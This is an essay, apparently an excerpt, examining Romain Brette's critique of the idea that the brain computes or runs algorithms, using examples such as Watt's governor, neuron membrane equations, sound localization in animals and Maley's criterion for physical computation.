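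This is an attractive way to study a single cell, but it doesn't exclude computation in groups of cells. Clairaut, Lalande and Lepaute were autonomous living beings, and together they computed the return of Halley's Comet. Brette could answer that they had a method and paper, and that neurons have neither. But that difference lies in the method and the paper, not in whether the members of the group are alive. "Community" is also a metaphor by Brette's own definition, since it describes cells with a word for people. That is no reason to reject it, but it should pass the same test as "computer", which is whether the relations carry over along with the word.

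In *Nature*, Àlex Gómez-Marín, one of the two referees of Brette's 2022 paper, praised the book for challenging "ossified theoretical frameworks that limit progress in the field" and for defending theory as more than an accessory to experiment. 王 reports that Tim Crane, in the *Times Literary Supplement*, found that the book argues forcefully that there is no reason to think the brain is literally a computer. 王 adds that the book's case is mostly theoretical, without much basis in experiments or engineering. I don't think this weakens Brette's criticism much, because showing that a concept doesn't fit may take no new experiment. It matters more for his proposal, because to test it, researchers would need to know what a community of living cells should do that a network of components would not.

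## Whether the brain runs algorithms or computes

The brain might run an algorithm even though nobody programs it, as a basic calculator runs the instructions its maker built in. It might also compute without running an algorithm, as a slide rule does. Brette thinks neuroscientists still need to provide evidence for both claims.

### Laws and steps

Brette doesn't count the solar system as running an algorithm, although it obeys laws. An algorithm needs separate steps, and the Sun and the other planets pull on Mars continuously. An astronomer who writes down these laws has a *model*, a description of how the planets move. Any theory of how the brain works is also a model, but only some of these theories are algorithms.

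On his blog, Brette compares a row of dominoes with a tent. Dominoes fall one after another, so their response to a push looks a bit like an algorithm. When someone pushes a tent, the poles, ropes and cloth pull on each other at once until it settles. Physicists can describe this exactly, but not as a list of steps. He thinks the brain is, on the face of it, more like the tent.

Brette also cites the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who in 1995 used James Watt's governor for steam engines to show how something can control a machine without an algorithm. An engine speeds up or slows down as its load changes, so something has to keep adjusting the steam valve. An algorithm might measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. Watt's governor adjusts the valve without measuring, comparing or calculating. Two arms with heavy balls hang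 from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage closes the valve a little, and when it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

If the arms have length l and the spindle turns at a steady rate ω, they settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where

cos θ = g / (lω²)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms half a meter long settle at about 60 degrees if the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at about 44 degrees if it turns 50 times. While the speed is changing, the formula doesn't hold, because the arms take time to move and their movement is already changing the speed. Van Gelder concluded that the governor not only runs no algorithm but doesn't even represent the engine's speed, since the angle and the speed continuously affect each other.

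Neurons work in a similar way. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how the voltage across a nerve fiber's membrane changes as its channels open and close. In the simplest case, where no channels open or close, the voltage just leaks back to its resting level. If v is the distance from that level, then

dv/dt = −v/τ

where τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. This is the equation for the cooling coffee again, with 1/τ in place of k. Suppose τ is 10 milliseconds and v starts at 10 millivolts. To simulate the membrane, a modeler can choose a time step Δt and have a laptop repeatedly subtract (Δt/τ)v from v. With a step of 5 milliseconds, v halves at each step. With a step of 1 millisecond, it loses a tenth.

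| Method | Number of steps | v after 10 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 5 ms step | 2 | 2.50 mV |
| Simulation, 1 ms step | 10 | 3.49 mV |
| Exact solution | none | 3.68 mV |

The Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe a neuron's membrane as a *dynamical system*, a set of quantities that change over time according to laws. Many different algorithms can simulate the same system, and the modeler chooses their steps, which the membrane itself doesn't carry out. As Brette wrote in 2018, the algorithm implements a simulation of the model, which is different from the model implementing an algorithm.

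This is a good reply to the claim that the brain must run algorithms because computers can simulate it. But a laptop runs algorithms even though its voltages also obey differential equations and an engineer simulating its transistors would have to choose a time step too. So a brain might run algorithms at some coarser level, even if no membrane does. Brette accepts this, writing in the same post that algorithms can probably describe some of what the brain does, but only at a fairly abstract level.

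### Matching the steps

For the claim to be true at that level, Brette wants its defenders to say which states of the brain stand for the algorithm's values and which changes in the brain are its operations. There must also be a sequence of operations, not just an input and an output. And each step has to match what the brain does next, which is the condition he set for metaphors. Let F be one step of the algorithm, s its current state, m the mapping from the algorithm's states to physical ones, and Φ the physical change during that step. Then the condition is

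m(F(s)) = Φ(m(s))

A two-bit electronic counter meets this condition. F adds 1, and m maps each 1 to a high voltage and each 0 to a low one. Adding 1 to 01 gives 10. The map m takes 01 to low-high and 10 to high-low, and a circuit that starts at low-high moves to high-low at the next tick. The same holds for the other numbers, provided the counter returns to 00 after 11, so the circuit does count.

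A system can give the right answer without meeting the condition. Brette's example is a box of gas with a heater and a pressure gauge. The pressure is P = nRT/V, where n is the amount of gas, R a constant, T the temperature and V the volume. A mole of gas in a 25-liter box has a pressure of about 100 kilopascals at 300 kelvin and 110 at 330. No part of the box does any multiplication, but it gives the right value for a computable function because molecules hit the walls harder when the gas is hotter.

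The condition is hard for brains to meet because their activity keeps changing. In the Brain Inspired interview, Brette says that the paper is the most neglected part of calculating with pen and paper. When someone doing a long multiplication writes down an intermediate result, it stays the same until they need it, but a neuron's voltage doesn't. Neuroscientists therefore often use the firing rate, the number of impulses (*spikes*) in some window of time, as the value.

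But Brette points out that a rate over a window is not a state that determines what happens next. Suppose that each incoming spike raises the voltage of the membrane above by 5 millivolts and that the neuron fires at 15. Five spikes spread evenly over 100 milliseconds never raise the voltage above about 6 millivolts, because most of it leaks away between spikes, but five spikes only 2 milliseconds apart take it past 15. The neuron fires only in the second case, even though the rate over the 100 milliseconds is 50 spikes per second in both, and a step defined on rates would have to give the same result both times.

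Brette adds that such a mapping seems possible only where signals flow one way, and that every known nervous system has loops. This is less convincing, because a flip-flop is also a loop, with each of its two transistors acting on the other, and engineers build counters out of flip-flops. The important difference is again that flip-flops settle first. Networks of neurons may sometimes settle too, and Brette says in the interview that he sees no problem with a dynamical system carrying out computations, but he denies that the whole brain consists of units like flip-flops.

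To match an algorithm's steps to the brain, researchers also have to decide which activity stands for what. They usually use a *neural code*, a rule that relates spikes to things in the world. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, gave three reasons to doubt that such codes can show what activity stands for. First, a neuron's firing depends on details of the experiment that its spike count doesn't specify, so the count alone doesn't identify the stimulus. Second, a code informs only someone who already knows what it refers to, but an animal has to find out about the world for itself. Third, a code implies a chain from stimulus to message to response, whereas spikes are events through which neurons continually act on each other.

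In one of the paper's 27 commentaries, Reeke (2019) went further than Brette and wrote that algorithms "cannot be found in the brain". Brette's arguments don't support such a strong conclusion. They show that a correlation between spikes and a stimulus is poor evidence for a step in an algorithm. Researchers could get better evidence by changing the activity that supposedly holds an intermediate value and checking whether the later steps change as the algorithm predicts.

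In the Brain Inspired interview, Brette and his interviewer use cycling to discuss whether algorithms are hidden beneath behavior that doesn't look algorithmic. "Push with the left foot, push with the right foot, repeat" looks like an algorithm, but a child who follows it will fall over, because it leaves out how to balance. The interviewer suggests that a neuroscientist would say the brain does the missing computations. Brette answers that this is a theory, and that nobody can see that it's true just by watching someone ride.

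### Locating a sound

In 2022 Brette examined the word "computation" through an example from his own research, how animals tell where a sound comes from. One cue is that a sound from the right reaches the right ear first. As an illustration, treat the ears as two points in open air, d = 0.2 meters apart, and put a distant source 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead. The sound has to travel an extra d sin θ, or 0.1 meters, to reach the left ear. At a speed c of 343 meters per second, the delay is

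Δt = d sin θ / c ≈ 0.29 ms

An engineer who measured this delay could recover the angle:

θ = arcsin(cΔt / d) ≈ 30°

An animal could instead turn toward the ear that the sound reaches first and stop when the delay is zero. After it had turned 10 degrees, the delay would be 0.20 milliseconds. After 20 degrees it would be 0.10, and after 30 the animal would be facing the source. Nothing in the animal would need to have the value 30 or work out an arcsine. Like the governor, the animal would keep responding to a quantity that its own movement changes.

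This wouldn't work for every sound, because some, like the snap of a twig, may happen only once. Barn owls can turn accurately toward a sound that ends before their heads begin to move, so the sound must leave some change in the owl that lasts after it ends. That change might be a record of the direction, but the delay might instead set the strength of the turn directly, as the strength of a kick sets how far a ball goes.

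Someone who says that the brain computes the direction of a sound may mean only that the animal behaves appropriately. Then both the engineer's formula and the turning method would count as computing it, and Brette asks why one shouldn't simply say that the animal perceives where the sound is. If the speaker means that the brain runs an algorithm, success at the task isn't enough evidence, as the example of the turning animal shows. The speaker may also mean that the brain produces a *representation*, a state that stands for the direction and can be correct or incorrect. Brette quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "there is no computation without representation". On this reading, the neuroscientist has to explain what makes some neural activity a representation.

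Researchers who study how the brain locates sounds have argued for years about which neural activity represents a sound's position. Brette describes two theories in the Brain Inspired interview. In one, each neuron represents a particular position, and in the other, the average activity of each half of the brain represents the sound's position. Both quantities vary with the position of the sound, so the same recordings fit both theories. He thinks researchers could make more progress by asking what the neurons do next, such as how their firing helps to turn the head.

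In *What is computational neuroscience (XXV)*, Brette argues that most models of perception in the field are hybrids of a neural model and an abstract one. His criticism extends to a model of sound location that he published with Dan Goodman in 2010. In such a hybrid, the simulated neurons respond to the sound, but a procedure outside them turns their activity into an estimate of the angle, so the modeler, rather than the simulated brain, does the last part of the computation.

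### Maley's criterion

Maley accepts that computing requires representations and asks what else it requires. Maley points out that the theory of computation doesn't settle which physical objects compute, just as number theory doesn't settle how many clouds are in a photograph. Settling that requires a criterion that applies to physical things. Maley proposes that an object computes if it has a mechanism that manipulates representations, and that mechanism responds to and changes only the physical property that does the representing.

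A digital circuit can represent 86 as 1010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. An analog circuit can represent it as 86 volts. Both circuits use voltage to represent the number, so a mechanism that changes the voltages in the right way is computing. Warming the circuit with a hair dryer or painting it red is not computing, and neither is wiping away the top half of an "86" on a blackboard, even though what remains looks a bit like "00".

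This definition avoids several of Brette's objections because it requires neither a programmer nor steps. The analog computer that tracked the cooling coffee meets it. Maley doesn't count elevators and light switches as computers, even though they have distinct states that change by rules, because those states don't represent anything.

Both writers want to avoid making computation depend on how someone looks at a system. In the Brain Inspired interview, Brette attributes such a view to the philosopher Oron Shagrir, and jokes that if it were right, Turing and von Neumann could have saved themselves a lot of work by looking at a rock in the right way.

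Maley's example of neural computation is how moths escape from bats, which the biologist Kenneth Roeder studied. Bats hunt by listening for the echoes of their cries. The cries make neurons in the moth's ear fire, and louder cries make them fire faster. The moth steers away from faint cries, but when they are loud enough, it flies erratically or closes its wings. On Maley's account, the firing rate represents how loud the sound is, or how close the bat is, and the circuits that control the wings use that rate to select a response. He counts this as analog computation because one magnitude stands for another, as in a slide rule.

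Maley calls the claim that brains compute falsifiable because it would be false if brains had no representations, or if their mechanisms responded to the wrong properties. Researchers could test the second possibility in the moth by stimulating the nerve from its ear at different rates in silence and seeing whether the moth responds as it does to bats. Then they could change the timing of the spikes without changing their rate. If that altered the moth's response, the response would depend partly on something other than the rate. Neurons also respond to temperature and hormones, so the word "only" in the criterion has to be read loosely, as it does for laptops, which make errors when they overheat.

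### Representing or causing

The other possibility is harder to test. One can describe the whole escape without the word "represents". Loud sounds make the neurons fire fast, and fast firing makes the moth close its wings. Brette would ask what calling the firing rate a representation adds to this description. By his own standard, it should add that the rate can be wrong.

Suppose a researcher plays loud bat cries through a loudspeaker, and the moth closes its wings and drops. The firing rate is wrong if it represents how close a bat is, because there is no bat, but right if it represents how loud the sound is. Maley mentions both readings and doesn't choose between them, since the example doesn't depend on the choice. But the neurons do the same thing on either reading, so recording from them can't settle whether the moth made a mistake. In *Neural coding*, a reply to the commentaries on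 his earlier paper, Brette (2019) makes a similar complaint about "decoding". The word literally describes what an experimenter does with recorded spikes, and an animal has no use for a translation of its own spikes into a description of the stimulus.

Heart cells fire faster when a person runs faster, but the commentators Schultz and Gava denied that the cells encode running speed. In the same reply, Brette answered that they hadn't explained why this relation doesn't count as a code if similar relations in the brain do.

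A defender of Maley could appeal to evolution. Moths that dropped at loud cries survived more often because loud cries usually came from nearby bats. The circuit's function is therefore to respond to nearness, and the moth that drops for a loudspeaker has made a mistake, whatever an observer thinks. The heart's firing has a different function, which is to move blood, so it needn't represent running speed. This answer is reasonable, and it bases the standard of correctness on what the animal needs, as Brette thinks one should.

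But Watt's governor also has a part whose function is to vary with something and to control a response. The philosopher William Bechtel argued in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because the valve uses it as a stand-in for the speed. If so, the governor meets Maley's criterion about as well as the moth does, and van Gelder's best example of something that doesn't compute is a small analog computer. Maley could accept this. But the claim that brains compute would then mean only that brains contain parts that work somewhat like governors, and many neuroscientists mean much more by it.

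A more demanding test is whether neural activity preserves relations between the things it supposedly represents. In *Is the Brain a Computer?*, the neuroscientist Michael Halassa rejects the comparison with a laptop but argues that the brain computes in the broader sense of transforming inputs into outputs. His example is a circuit of fewer than fifty neurons whose connections appear to carry out *phasor arithmetic*, arithmetic on quantities that have a size and an angle, like arrows.

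Neurons could do this simply by adding up activity. Suppose that the activity around a ring of neurons rises and falls like a cosine wave, with the height of the wave standing for an arrow's length and the position of its peak for the arrow's direction. An arrow of length 3 pointing to 0 degrees and one of length 4 pointing to 90 degrees add up to an arrow of length 5 pointing to about 53 degrees. The waves add up in the same way:

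3 cos x + 4 cos(x − 90°) ≈ 5 cos(x − 53°)

If one set of neurons had the first pattern, another had the second, and a third set added them, the result would match the sum of the arrows whatever their lengths and directions. That would meet Brette's condition for a single operation and be much better evidence of computation than the moth's spike rate, because the neurons would preserve the relations between values as well as the values themselves. An algorithm in his sense needs a sequence of operations, so this addition alone would not be one. Researchers would also have to show that the rest of the brain uses the sum.

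Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed researchers and discussed the survey on a panel published by The Transmitter (2025). They found that many researchers were uncertain which brain activity counts as a representation and preferred to describe the activity in terms of causes. So even if most neuroscientists accepted Maley's criterion, they could still disagree about whether a particular circuit meets it.

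Two guests on the December 2026 panel of The Transmitter had earlier taken quite different approaches. Favela, with Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues (2022), looked for an alternative to the computer metaphor. Pitkow still looks for algorithms. In his interview with Middlebrooks, *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains* (2025), he discussed how the messy constraints of evolution shape the brain's optimal algorithms. Others are trying to work out what physical computation is. *What makes computation possible in brains?*, by Nima Dehghani (The Transmitter, 2026), presents a formal account of how it can arise in physical systems such as brains. Middlebrooks, who hosts these discussions, told Brette that he had struggled to define computation when Favela asked him to.
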